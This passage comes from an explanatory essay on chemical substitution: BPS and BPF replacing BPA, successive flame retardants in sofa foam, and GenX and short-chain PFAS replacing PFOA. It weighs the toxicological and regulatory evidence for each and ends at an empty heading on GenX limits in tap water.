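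Cell studies are consistent with Hunt's experiments, though the compounds differ in strength. Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies, most of them done in cells, and concluded that the hormonal activity of both substitutes was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. On average, BPF was about as strong an oestrogen mimic as BPA, and BPS was about a third as strong. Guynup describes a 2017 experiment at the University of Naples in which all seven bisphenol compounds tested on breast cancer cells acted like oestrogen, three of them more strongly than BPA.

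Concerns about BPA and its alternatives extend beyond oestrogen receptors to egg cells. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, a review, covers research on damage to the spindle, the structure that sorts chromosomes when a cell divides. Six of seven live-animal studies of BPA found such damage, as did all five studies of its alternatives. A 2016 study, *Exposure to the BPA-Substitute Bisphenol S Causes Unique Alterations of Germline Function*, suggests that BPS also harms reproductive cells in ways that BPA does not, so a test designed around BPA's known effects could miss some of the damage.

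Many of these studies show that BPS does harm but don't measure whether it does more or less than BPA, so they can't establish the third premise. The title of one literature review, *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects Comparable to or Worse than Bisphenol A*, makes a comparison, but the review notes that one of its sources, a 2015 experiment on BPS and BPF, did not compare their potencies.

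The human evidence is weaker still. Yang and Yu cite studies linking BPS with type 2 diabetes and BPF with poorer sperm quality, but such links may not be causal. *Urinary bisphenol exposure and risk of type 1 diabetes and glycemic traits* compared 55 Chinese children who had type 1 diabetes with 55 who did not. The children with diabetes had more BPA and BPF in their urine, but less than a third as much BPS. There is no good reason to conclude from this that BPS protects children from diabetes. The urine samples reflected about a day's exposure and were taken after the children became ill, which may well have changed what they ate and drank.

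### The dispute over a safe dose of BPA

Whether BPS is worse than BPA also depends on how dangerous BPA is, which experts disagree about by a factor of thousands. EFSA sets a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 it set a temporary figure for BPA of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In 2023, after reviewing more than 800 newer studies, it cut this to 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. One newspaper calculated that a 70-kilogram person who eats a standard can of tuna takes in about 264 times the new limit from it.

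EFSA based the cut on mice exposed to BPA early in life, which developed more of a certain type of immune cell. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency formally disagreed, because a change in the number of these cells is not itself an illness and, in their view, the evidence did not show it would lead to one. The German institute proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, told Guynup that the evidence for BPA's safety is "robust".

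This argument can reverse the ranking of the three chemicals. Yang and Yu report proposed daily limits of 0.37 nanograms per kilogram for BPS and 8.09 for BPF, which a recent study derived from evidence of declining semen quality in men. (They write that the BPF limit is close to EFSA's new one for BPA, but by their own figures it is the BPS limit that is close.)

| Daily limit for BPA, per kg of body weight | Compared with the proposed BPS limit of 0.37 ng |
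|---|---|
| 4 micrograms (EFSA, 2015) | BPS appears about 11,000 times more hazardous |
| 200 nanograms (German institute, 2023) | BPS appears about 540 times more hazardous |
| 0.2 nanograms (EFSA, 2023) | BPS appears about half as hazardous |

The limits behind these ratios are based on different kinds of harm, in different species, with different allowances for uncertainty, so the ratios don't measure how the two chemicals compare. An advocate could cite the first row to argue that the switch to BPS was a disaster, or the last to argue that it was an improvement. Experiments that test BPA and its substitutes on the same animals or cells are better evidence, and they suggest that the hazards are broadly similar.

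### Food cans

Diet is the main source of BPA for most people, so the replacement in can linings may matter more than the one in receipts. Can makers are widely reported to have turned mainly to acrylic and polyester coatings. These aren't bisphenols, so BPA's effect on oestrogen receptors is no reason to expect the same effect from them. They could have other hazards and need testing for those, but the case against BPS and BPF doesn't apply to them. One coatings company kept epoxy and screened possible ingredients for hormonal activity before choosing a new one.

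Some cans do contain a close relative of BPA. Sieck and colleagues note that manufacturers also use BPF in epoxy linings for canned food, and Ye and colleagues cite a report of BPS leaching from food cans. It is unclear how common either is. In *Urinary bisphenol levels and blood pressure after soda consumption*, researchers gave 103 women soft drinks from cans, plastic bottles or glass bottles. They found BPA in 43.1% of the urine samples, BPF in 24.8% and BPS in 10.3%, so the women were still exposed to BPA most often.

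### Which premises held

The first premise, that the rule itself changes what is sold, held best for European receipts. BPA-based paper still had more than a quarter of the market in 2019, before a legal limit made it unlawful to sell. The American ban on BPA in baby bottles mostly confirmed a change that had already happened. Rules can still reduce exposure, however. Sieck and colleagues found that 47 of 58 attempts to cut people's exposure to bisphenols and phthalates, a group of plastic softeners, succeeded, and that policies had larger effects than changes in diet or medical equipment.

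The second premise, that users switch rather than stop, also holds for receipts. Shops kept printing them, and BPS became the leading developer. In food packaging and bottles, much of the demand also seems to have switched, but to materials without bisphenols rather than to the substitute blamed in the standard account.

The third premise is unproven. If the rise in BPS equalled a third of the fall in women's BPA levels, BPS would have to do about three times as much harm per microgram to cancel out the benefit, leaving aside any harm from the other replacements. The average in Rochester and Bolden's review suggests that BPS is a weaker oestrogen mimic than BPA. Total harm from the two chemicals in the US therefore probably fell, unless BPS has an unidentified, more serious effect. Cashiers may not have benefited, because BPS replaced a much larger share of the BPA in the paper they handle.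 For them, a substitute only moderately worse than BPA could have increased the harm.

The fourth premise, that regulators are slow to act on the substitute, is the best supported. California first listed BPA under Proposition 65 in 2013 but did not list BPS until 29 December 2023, according to *Bisphenol S (BPS) Added to the Proposition 65 List for Reproductive Toxicity* from OEHHA, the state office that keeps the list. In December 2025, the office added harm to developing children as a second ground for the listing, in its *Notice to Interested Parties* (2025). The EU's 2020 limit for receipts applied only to BPA.

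Regulators could have acted sooner. Knox and colleagues found that a phthalate called DiNP became more common in Americans' urine as it replaced a related chemical that California had already listed. After California listed DiNP too, in 2013, its median level fell by 65% between the next two survey rounds. *Evaluating the efficiency of the 2020 ban of BPA and BPS* describes how Switzerland banned both chemicals from receipts at the same time, before BPS could replace BPA.

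## One replacement after another: flame retardants

Flame retardants are chemicals that manufacturers add to foam, fabric and plastic to make them harder to ignite. Since the 1970s, companies have repeatedly swapped one for another as evidence of harm accumulated. Heather Stapleton, an environmental chemist at Duke University, called this "The Chemical Conveyor Belt" in a 2014 presentation published by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment. Regulators removed individual chemicals but kept the flammability tests that gave manufacturers a reason to use flame retardants.

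### From pyjamas to sofas

The first switch involved children's pyjamas. In 1977 Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames warned in the journal *Science* that flame retardants might cause cancer. That year the US banned one of them, brominated tris, from children's sleepwear because it might cause cancer, according to the Silent Spring Institute's *flame retardant follow up factsheet* (2019). Manufacturers turned to chlorinated tris (TDCPP), a similar molecule with chlorine instead of bromine. In 1978 Blum, Ames and a colleague reported that chlorinated tris causes genetic mutations. Pyjama makers stopped using it before the end of the decade, but other manufacturers could still use it.

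By then California had introduced a furniture standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). From 1975 it required the polyurethane foam in furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds, with little loss of foam and no continued burning. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* explains that many manufacturers made all their American furniture to this standard because making it separately for California was inconvenient.

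Manufacturers often passed flammability tests by adding PentaBDE to foam. PentaBDE is one of three commercial mixtures of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). Manufacturers in the US and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mainly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. It does not bond chemically to the foam, so it escapes into house dust, which people get on their hands and swallow.

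In the 1990s researchers found PBDEs building up in food webs and human tissue. The molecules resemble thyroid hormones, and in experiments on rodents, fish and birds they disturbed thyroid regulation and brain development. Americans had up to ten times as much PBDE in their bodies as Europeans. *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that house dust in California contained 7 to 10 times as much of the PentaBDE chemicals as dust elsewhere in the US and Canada. The paper says the high levels may be an unintended consequence of TB 117.

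By 2004 California and the EU had banned PentaBDE. Its only US manufacturer, Chemtura, agreed with the EPA to stop making it by 1 January 2005. According to *Urinary Tetrabromobenzoic Acid (TBBA) as a Biomarker of Exposure*, Chemtura had already introduced a mixture called Firemaster 550 in 2003 to replace PentaBDE in foam.

### What the new sofas contained

Companies did not have to tell buyers which retardant a sofa contained, so researchers had to test the foam. Stapleton, Sharma and colleagues (2012), in *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches*, analysed foam from 102 sofas bought between 1985 and 2010. Volunteers cut small pieces from their own sofas and posted them to the laboratory.

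| Retardant found | Bought before 2005 (41 sofas) | Bought 2005–2010 (61 sofas) |
|---|---|---|
| PentaBDE | 39% | 2% |
| Chlorinated tris | 24% | 52% |
| Firemaster 550 | 5% | 18% |
| Chlorinated tris with PentaBDE or Firemaster 550 | 5% | 3% |
| Phosphate mixtures without chlorine or bromine | 0% | 16% |
| V6, another chlorinated phosphate | 0% | 2% |
| Little or none | 27% | 7% |

PentaBDE almost disappeared from new sofas, but the share treated with some retardant rose from 73% to 93%. A likelier reason for the rise than the phase-out is that more manufacturers outside California had begun to follow TB 117. Before 2005, sofas sold in California seemed more likely to contain a retardant than those sold elsewhere, but afterwards there was no significant difference.

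The volunteers came from email lists and public meetings, so the percentages may not match the national market. But the fall in PentaBDE is too large to dismiss as a sampling effect, and the increase in chlorinated tris was statistically significant. Chlorinated tris was already the second most common retardant before 2005, so the phase-out expanded an existing use.

The Silent Spring Institute tested dust from a group of California homes in 2006 and again in 2011. Levels of PentaBDE had fallen significantly, while those of the ingredients of Firemaster 550 had increased. Three-quarters of the homes also had brominated tris in their dust, more than 30 years after the sleepwear ban.

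Biomonitoring has found a similar pattern in people. PBDE levels have fallen in blood, while breakdown products of organophosphates, the group that includes chlorinated tris, have risen in urine. The two trends are hard to compare directly because blood tests partly reflect old exposure to PBDEs, which stay in the body for years, while urine tests reflect recent exposure to organophosphates, which leave quickly.

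### DecaBDE and its near twin

Demand for DecaBDE was much higher than for PentaBDE. *Update of the risk assessment of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) in food* gives total demand in 2001 as 56,150 tonnes for DecaBDE and 7,500 tonnes for PentaBDE. Manufacturers used DecaBDE in curtains, furnishing fabrics, plastics and electronics. The US phase-out, due to finish in December 2012, was prompted by concern that DecaBDE was toxic to the nervous system and could break down into the chemicals in the mixtures already withdrawn.

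The main replacement for DecaBDE was decabromodiphenyl ethane (DBDPE), which has a similar structure. Both molecules have two rings with five bromine atoms each, but DBDPE has a short carbon bridge between the rings where DecaBDE has an oxygen atom.

In October 2025 an EU committee agreed that DBDPE was a substance of very high concern because it is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things (National Law Review, *ECHA's Member State Committee Identifies DBDPE as SVHC*, 2025). The EU added it to its Candidate List the following month (Swedish Chemicals Agency, *PRIO has been updated with information on a new substance*, 2025). The listing places some duties on suppliers but does not ban DBDPE.

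On 10 November 2025 the European Commission asked ECHA to prepare restrictions on DBDPE and two other retardants, TBPH and BTBPE. pinfa's *Call for evidence* (2026) reports that ECHA took evidence until 18 March 2026 and also asked about 19 related chemicals that might be added later. pinfa represents makers of retardants without bromine or chlorine, who would gain from a restriction. TBPH is an ingredient of Firemaster 550, and *Semi-Volatile Organic Compounds in Car Dust* describes BTBPE as a replacement for OctaBDE, the third PBDE mixture. The EU is therefore preparing to restrict a successor to each of the three PBDE mixtures it had already phased out or restricted.

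Two of the successors are also candidates for a worldwide ban. Norway nominated DBDPE for the Stockholm Convention, and the Council of the EU (2026) decided on 30 March to nominate TBPH. The convention's scientific committee was due to screen both for the first time in September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Stockholm Convention POPs Review Committee 22*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) estimated that a binding decision on TBPH would take at least three years.

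Two cases are good evidence that governments act late on substitutes. Chemtura introduced Firemaster 550 in 2003, and the EU nominated one of its ingredients for global elimination 23 years later. California added chlorinated tris to its Proposition 65 list of carcinogens in 2011, 33 years after researchers found it to be a mutagen.

### Whether each replacement was worse

Replacing brominated tris with chlorinated tris appears to have achieved little. Both were mutagens and raised concern about cancer, and nobody had good enough data on people to say which was more dangerous.

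The replacement of PentaBDE with chlorinated tris is harder to judge. Chlorinated tris has the advantage that it doesn't build up in the body as PBDEs do. But the sofas treated with it contained about 44 milligrams of retardant per gram of foam, compared with about 20 for PentaBDE. If harm is compared per use, meaning per treated sofa, the larger dose counts against the substitute.

In 2006 the CPSC estimated that an adult who lived with furniture treated with chlorinated tris for a lifetime had a 300 in a million risk of cancer from it. The CPSC considers regulation when the risk exceeds one in a million. It also estimated that adults were getting twice the acceptable daily dose for harms other than cancer, and children five times. Stapleton and colleagues point out that these estimates used modelled rather than measured exposure. The estimates give reason for concern about chlorinated tris,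 but there is no comparable estimate for PentaBDE to show which flame retardant made furniture more harmful.

Firemaster 550 contains both brominated and phosphate ingredients. The EU has found that TBPH, one of the brominated ingredients, is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, the same properties that made PentaBDE objectionable. DBDPE shares these properties. They do not establish how toxic either chemical is, but they will make any harm discovered later difficult to undo.

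In *The Value of Alternatives Assessment*, Weis (2016) writes that many substitutes for certain brominated retardants may be as concerning as the originals, citing an experiment on zebrafish behaviour. *Project TENDR* (Bennett, Bellinger and colleagues, 2016), a statement by scientists and health advocates, lists PBDEs among the chemicals for which evidence shows or strongly suggests harm to the developing brain. It adds that many replacements resemble other neurotoxic chemicals but lack adequate testing. This is a strong reason to test the replacements, though only weak evidence that they are worse than PBDEs.

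The phosphate retardants without chlorine or bromine may be an improvement, but *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies* cites studies linking some organophosphates to hormonal effects, preterm birth, asthma and allergies. Organophosphates differ greatly from one another. According to pinfa's *European Commission on chemicals policy* (2026), the Commission has asked ECHA to investigate them, although regulators already consider some types unproblematic. ECHA has recommended no action on several groups of retardants that contain neither bromine nor chlorine. A substitute need not be chemically similar to the original; in insulation foam, a polymer replaced the retardant HBCDD.

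The evidence therefore supports three of the four premises for furniture foam: taking PentaBDE off the market greatly reduced its use, manufacturers switched to substitutes, and regulators were slow to deal with them. The evidence does not establish the fourth premise, that the substitutes did at least as much harm per sofa. This gap matters more than it did for BPA in food packaging, because almost every manufacturer that gave up PentaBDE had to find another way to pass TB 117. With a diversion share close to 100%, the result depends almost entirely on whether the substitutes were worse.

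Old products also delay the benefit of a ban. Years after the phase-out, Stapleton and colleagues still found PentaBDE in about a sixth of the sofas they tested. Daily Baltic's *Banned flame retardants still expose Europeans to toxic chemicals* (2026) describes a review that found PBDEs becoming less common in outdoor air and surface water but persisting indoors, including in some black food containers. People can be exposed to both the old chemical and its replacement for years after a switch.

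### The case for fire safety

Defenders of flame retardants argue that they save lives by slowing fires. Richard Gann, a fire scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warned that one burning chair can "take your whole house down" (quoted in Betts, 2008, *New Thinking on Flame Retardants*). Once flames get through the fabric into the foam, the fire can quickly reach flashover, when nearly everything combustible in the room ignites at once. If a retardant prevents that, banning it without a good replacement could lead to more deaths.

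But TB 117 tested only the foam, so passing it did not establish that a finished sofa would resist a real fire. In a house, the cover usually catches fire first, and the fire may be much larger than the test flame by the time it reaches the foam. *Hand-Me-Down Hazard* refers to findings that retardants in foam may not provide the protection people assume.

The CPSC estimated a lifetime cancer risk from chlorinated tris of 300 in a million, or about 4 cancers per million people a year over a 70-year lifetime. To break even on cancer alone, the retardant would have to prevent roughly 4 fire deaths a year for every million people living with treated furniture, or somewhat fewer, since not every cancer is fatal. Home fires of all kinds kill roughly 8 Americans per million each year. A retardant in sofa foam could conceivably prevent 4 of those deaths, but it would have to work very well. If the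 CPSC's model overstated exposure tenfold, though, preventing 0.4 deaths per million a year would be enough.

The bromine industry also disputes how easily manufacturers can switch. Its trade association, BSEF (2024), says the EU's strategy seriously misjudges how far one retardant can replace another, and expects transition periods and perhaps exemptions. This is a reasonable argument for giving some uses more time, because a retardant that suits sofa foam may not suit the plastic in a circuit board. It is a weaker argument for keeping retardants in products that can meet a sensible fire standard without them.

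### Changing the test

In 2013 California replaced the open-flame test for foam with a smoulder test, which checks whether furniture resists a smouldering source such as a dropped cigarette. Manufacturers could pass the new test by choosing a suitable cover fabric or adding a barrier layer. The change took effect in January 2014 and removed the need for chemical retardants in upholstered furniture bought in the state, according to *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring*. The federal government adopted the same standard nationwide in 2021.

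Under earlier restrictions, manufacturers had to stop using a particular chemical, but their foam still had to pass the flame test. The new standard let them stop using retardants altogether, so the diversion share could fall from nearly 100% towards zero. It also made the dispute over which retardant was worst less important, because a sofa without retardants contains no substitute to assess.

This remedy is more credible because sofas without retardants were already on sale. In the 2012 study, 19% of the sofas bought outside California contained little or no retardant, while all but one of the 24 bought in California were treated. Much of the demand for retardants came from the standard, not from people who wanted treated foam.

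The new test did not itself prohibit retardants, and it did nothing about the chemicals in old sofas. It also no longer covered fires started by small open flames, such as candles and lighters, which TB 117 was meant to address. If treated foam had been preventing many of those fires, more people would have died after the change, and their deaths would not be counted in a study of chemical exposure.

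It also did not affect electronics, where other fire standards continued to create demand for retardants such as DBDPE. A regulator can remove the need for a chemical only where the product works without it. For example, shops can email receipts instead of printing them on treated paper, but food cans still need a lining to keep the food off the metal.

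## Exchanging one hazard for another: short-chain PFAS and GenX

When manufacturers stopped using PFOS and PFOA, two PFAS that stay in the human body for years, many switched to shorter-chain PFAS. The body gets rid of these quickly, but they spread further in water and are harder to filter out. One of them, GenX, became known as more toxic than PFOA, the chemical it replaced. The US regulator's 2021 figures supported that claim, but its current figures indicate that PFOA is more toxic, mainly because scientists have since learned more about PFOA.

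### What chain length changes

A typical PFAS molecule has a chain of carbon atoms surrounded by fluorine atoms, with a chemical group at one end. The chain repels both water and oil, while the end group is attracted to water, which makes PFAS useful in stain-proof coatings and firefighting foam. The carbon-fluorine bond is one of the strongest in organic chemistry, and the fluorine atoms shield the carbon, so sunlight, bacteria and the body's enzymes, which break down most organic chemicals, have little effect on the chain.

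PFOA and PFOS each have eight carbon atoms. They bind to proteins in the blood, and the kidneys reabsorb much of what they filter out, so the level in a person's blood takes roughly three years to halve for PFOA and up to about five for PFOS. GenX has six carbon atoms, with an oxygen atom interrupting the chain, and studies of exposed workers suggest that its level halves within days. But GenX lasts about as long as PFOA in the environment and moves more easily through water, according to EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for GenX Chemicals* (2023). Researchers have found traces of it in Arctic seawater.

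Shorter chains are also harder to remove from drinking water. Waterworks often use activated carbon, but short chains cling to it poorly compared with long, water-repelling ones. In the 2016 paper *Legacy and Emerging Perfluoroalkyl Substances Are Important Drinking Water Contaminants*, Sun, Arevalo and colleagues stirred powdered carbon into river water for an hour, at the highest dose a treatment plant could realistically use. The carbon removed more than 80% of PFOA but less than 40% of GenX. Other methods, such as reverse osmosis, can remove short chains, but at a higher cost.

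### The phase-outs and what happened to people's blood

In 1998 3M told the EPA that it had found PFOS in people's blood and in the environment. Two years later it announced that it would stop making the chemical by the end of 2002. The phase-out of PFOA took longer. DuPont and other companies used PFOA as a processing aid in making fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans and cable insulation. In 2006 the EPA began a voluntary programme with eight manufacturers to eliminate PFOA from their emissions and products by 2015. Dosunmu and colleagues report that DuPont was also under pressure from a farmer's lawsuit and an EPA fine of $10.25 million for failing to report evidence of risk.

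The phase-outs greatly reduced exposure to PFOS and PFOA. In the US national health survey, the average level of PFOS in blood fell from about 30 nanograms per millilitre in 1999–2000 to about 4 in 2017–18, and PFOA fell from about 5 to 1.4. If all exposure to PFOS had stopped in 2000 and levels had halved every five years, about 8% would have remained by 2018. In fact, 14% remained, which suggests that most of the exposure stopped.

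Blood tests are much less useful for tracking replacements that leave the body within days. The same survey found GenX in about 1.2% of 2,682 urine samples from 2013–14.

Sun and colleagues measured the switch more directly by comparing the PFAS in a North Carolina town's river water in 2006 and 2013. In 2006, long chains made up 80–85% of the carboxylic acids, the group that includes PFOA. By 2013, short chains made up 76%. Concentrations of PFOS and PFOA stayed about the same, so the town had the new contaminants as well as the old.

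Some replacements compare well with the originals. 3M replaced PFOS in its stain repellents with PFBS, which has four carbon atoms. *PFAS Strategic Roadmap*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, lists an EPA safe daily dose for PFBS 15 times the one then in force for PFOS. Dosunmu and colleagues note that manufacturers often need more of a short-chain chemical to get the same performance, which may offset some of that advantage.

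### GenX in the Cape Fear River

GenX is the trade name of a process for making fluoropolymers without PFOA, but people also use it for the process's main chemical, HFPO dimer acid, and its ammonium salt. DuPont notified the EPA of both chemicals in 2008 and supplied toxicity studies of up to 28 days in mice and rats. The EPA allowed production under a 2009 order that required longer studies, including a two-year cancer study in rats. The order also required the company to capture at least 99% of the GenX in its air emissions and wastewater, according to *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, a review of US regulation. Regulators gave GenX more attention before its launch than they gave most substitutes for BPA or PentaBDE, but the long-term results arrived only after DuPont had begun switching to it.

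In 2012 researchers found GenX in the Cape Fear River, downstream of a plant near Fayetteville, North Carolina, that DuPont owned at the time and its spin-off Chemours owns now. Sun and colleagues then measured GenX at a waterworks further down the river between June and December 2013. The average was 631 nanograms per litre, eight times the combined average for the older PFAS they tested, and the peak was about 4,500. A year later they sampled the water after each stage of treatment and found that ozone, biological filters, ultraviolet light and chlorine had removed almost none of the GenX.

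More than 200,000 people were drinking water from the affected stretch of river. Hopkins (2018), in *GenX and other Recently Detected Drinking Water Contaminants*, notes that two scientific papers and a magazine article had attracted little local concern. Residents and state regulators became fully aware of the problem only in June 2017, when a Wilmington newspaper reported it. The state then made Chemours stop discharging GenX in its wastewater, and by the end of the year the typical concentration in local tap water was about 50 ng/L.

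The GenX contamination in Wilmington is probably the best-known case of a PFAS substitute polluting drinking water, but the phase-out of PFOA may not have caused much of it. Chemours told North Carolina that GenX had entered the river for several decades as a by-product of other manufacturing, which would mean that the pollution began long before GenX was used as a substitute. The company had also said that it captured the wastewater from its deliberate production of GenX and shipped it elsewhere. A polluter's account of its own discharges deserves some scepticism, but admitting to decades of pollution does not make the company look good. If the account is right, much of the GenX that Wilmington drank would have been in the river even if DuPont had kept using PFOA.

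GenX was also only part of the contamination. Sun and colleagues detected six related chemicals, some with much stronger signals than GenX, but had no reference samples for converting the signals into concentrations. Coastal Review reported that a later analysis of river samples from 2015 found PFAS of this type at levels reaching at least 130,000 ng/L, about 200 times the average for GenX two years earlier. Assessing GenX alone therefore leaves out most of the PFAS that people in Wilmington may have been drinking.

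### Is GenX more toxic than PFOA?

The EPA's main measure of toxicity is the reference dose, its equivalent of the tolerable daily intake that EFSA set for BPA. A lower reference dose means a more potent chemical. In October 2021, the agency published a final value for GenX of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, compared with the 20 it had set for PFOA in 2016. Bloomberg Law reported the news in *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021), and the Food Packaging Forum pointed out that GenX had been developed as a "sustainable substitute" for PFOA.

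But the EPA was already reassessing PFOA. Its draft value, released before the end of that year, was thousands of times lower than the old one. The final 2024 value, summarised in EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2025), is 0.03 nanograms. The ranking of the two chemicals depends entirely on which pair of values one compares:

| Values compared | GenX (ng/kg per day) | PFOA (ng/kg per day) | Result |
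|---|---|---|---|
| GenX draft 2018, PFOA 2016 | 80 | 20 | PFOA 4 times as potent |
| GenX final 2021, PFOA 2016 | 3 | 20 | GenX about 7 times as potent |
| GenX final 2021, PFOA draft 2021 | 3 | 0.0015 | PFOA 2,000 times as potent |
| GenX final 2021, PFOA final 2024 | 3 | 0.03 | PFOA 100 times as potent |

The claim that GenX is more hazardous than PFOA continued to appear after the figures behind it were out of date. *GenX uptake by wheat and rice in flooded and non-flooded soils*, published in 2023, still described GenX as apparently more hazardous and cited the 2016 values.

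Neither chemical changed, so the movement in the table comes from the evidence and from how the EPA handled gaps in it. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021) sets out the calculation for GenX. The agency started from a study in which mice given 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day showed no harmful effects on the liver. It converted this to an equivalent human dose of 0.01 milligrams, then divided by a series of safety margins:

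$$\frac{0.01\ \text{mg/kg per day}}{10 \times 3 \times 10 \times 10} \approx 0.000003\ \text{mg/kg per day}$$

The first 10 allows for people who are more sensitive than average, and the 3 allows for differences between mice and people. The other two 10s account for missing evidence, one for gaps in research on matters such as immune effects and the other for the use of a short study to set a lifetime limit. Without those two, the reference dose would be about 330 nanograms, and GenX would have looked much less potent than PFOA even in 2021. That ranking would not be fair, because the PFOA value had its own safety margins and the missing studies might have found harm. Still, the headline result reflected missing evidence about GenX at least as much as observed harm.

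Better evidence made PFOA look more harmful, and its reference dose fell by a factor of nearly 700 between 2016 and 2024. The 2024 value rests on studies of people, which linked PFOA to weaker vaccine responses in children, lower birth weight, and higher cholesterol in adults. The GenX value has no comparable human studies behind it. If equally thorough research lowered it by the same factor, GenX would again appear more potent than PFOA. There is no particular reason to expect so large a fall, but the current 100-fold gap is between a chemical studied in people and one studied mainly in rodents.

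### Dose, half-life and exposure

Even a perfect measure of potency would leave out exposure, which differed greatly between two places in Sun and colleagues' measurements. In 2013 the town upstream of the plant, where long-chain PFAS were still common, had an average of 46 ng/L of PFOA in its river water and no detectable GenX. The waterworks downstream had 631 ng/L of GenX and very little PFOA.

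A 70-kilogram adult who drank two litres of the downstream water a day would have swallowed 631 × 2 ÷ 70, or about 18 nanograms of GenX per kilogram. The upstream dose of PFOA was about 1.3 nanograms. Over time, however, a chemical with a long half-life builds up. With steady exposure, the amount in the body levels off at

$$\text{amount in the body} = \text{daily dose} \times \frac{\text{half-life in days}}{0.69}$$

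If the half-life in the body is roughly 1,000 days for PFOA and 4 days for GenX, a person who takes in the same amount every day eventually carries about 1,400 days' intake of PFOA but only about 6 days' intake of GenX.

| | GenX, downstream | PFOA, upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Average in river water, 2013 | 631 ng/L | 46 ng/L |
| Daily dose per kg of body weight | 18 ng | 1.3 ng |
| Amount eventually held per kg of body weight | about 100 ng | about 1,900 ng |
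| Dose compared with the final values in force in 2021 | 6 times the reference dose | 7% of the reference dose |
| Dose compared with current values | 6 times the reference dose | 44 times the reference dose |

People upstream swallowed a fourteenth as much as people downstream but would have ended up with about 18 times as much in their bodies. Only the downstream water was a concern under the 2021 values, but under the current ones, the PFOA upstream exceeded its safe dose by much more. These multiples measure how far each dose exceeded a cautious limit, not how many people became ill.

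The EPA's reference dose for PFOA already accounts for build-up in the body, because the agency worked back from the levels of PFOA in people's blood to the daily dose that would produce them. Multiplying the 100-fold difference in potency by the difference in half-life would therefore count the build-up twice. The difference in half-life matters separately once exposure stops, because a year after the water is cleaned up, a person still carries more than three-quarters of the PFOA but almost none of the GenX.

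Based on current reference doses, replacing PFOA with GenX would increase the harm from drinking water only if making the same amount of plastic caused people to swallow more than 100 times as much GenX as PFOA. GenX is more mobile and harder to filter out than PFOA, which increases exposure. In the carbon experiment, the share of GenX left in the water was at least three times the share of PFOA. But that is far less than a 100-fold difference, so the third premise, that the substitute is at least as harmful per use, looks doubtful for GenX. It is less doubtful for the other chemicals in the river, which have no reference doses to compare.

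People can also be exposed through sources other than drinking water. The EPA's 2021 assessment cites a state estimate that the Fayetteville plant may have released more than 2,700 pounds of GenX a year into the air. Rain five miles away contained up to 810 ng/L, more than the river average that first caused alarm. *Residential Garden Produce Harvested Near a Fluorochemical Manufacturer in North Carolina* found that home-grown food can be an important source of exposure to the group of chemicals that includes GenX.

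### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers wanted replacements that would not accumulate in people, and by that standard GenX seems to have succeeded. Researchers tested the blood of 344 Wilmington residents in 2017 and 2018 and found no GenX above the reporting limit of 2 nanograms per millilitre. An adult drinking two litres of water a day at the 2013 concentrations would have swallowed about 460,000 nanograms in a year. If most of that had stayed in the body, the concentration would have been more than 6 nanograms per gram, even if the GenX had spread evenly through every tissue. The EPA cautions that the tests coincided with the end of the discharges and that nobody knows whether the participants were drinking tap water. But PFOA would still have been detectable in people who had switched to bottled water months earlier.

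Defenders of GenX also think the EPA greatly overstated its toxicity. In *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX*, Thompson, Fitch and colleagues (2019) calculated a safe dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than 3,000 times the EPA's later figure. Most of them worked for ToxStrategies, a consultancy. Their value implies a drinking-water goal of 70,000 ng/L, and the average GenX concentration in the Cape Fear River would have been less than 1% of that.

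Part of the disagreement is about which animals to use. Thompson and colleagues based their figure on liver damage in a two-year study of rats, while the EPA used the shorter mouse study. GenX activates a protein called PPARα, which controls how the liver processes fat. Rodent livers respond to this much more strongly than human ones, so some of the effects seen in mice may not occur in people. The EPA considered this but concluded that the pattern of dying liver cells in the mice was relevant to human health.

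The two sides also disagree about effects on the immune system. Thompson and colleagues saw little sign of a problem, because in the main experiment only female mice on the highest dose had a weaker antibody response, and only by 7%. The EPA treated the shortage of immune studies as a reason for a larger safety margin. That caution is easier to defend after PFOA, for which children's responses to vaccines became one of the grounds for the much lower limit. However, it does not justify quoting the resulting figure as a measurement of how toxic GenX is.

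The manufacturers' case is weaker on environmental persistence. GenX leaves people's bodies within weeks of their last exposure, but it stays in rivers and groundwater much longer. If later research shows that it is harmful at low doses, the water will still be contaminated.

### The shortest chain

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is an extreme example of the same trade-off. It has only two carbon atoms, does not build up in the body as PFOA does, and appears to be far less toxic per dose than GenX. But it is extremely persistent and mobile, and ordinary water treatment does not remove it. Much of it forms in the air from refrigerants. The main refrigerant in new cars, HFO-1234yf, replaced one that warmed the climate much more, but almost all of what escapes turns into TFA. This continues a series of substitutions that began when chlorofluorocarbons replaced toxic gases in refrigerators.

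TFA levels in rain and groundwater have been rising. In 2025 the EU's chemicals agency consulted on a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, partly because of malformations in the offspring of exposed rabbits. At the doses people now get from water, TFA is probably a small risk. The concern is that concentrations will keep rising as long as emissions continue, with no practical way to lower them.

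### The limit on GenX in tap water

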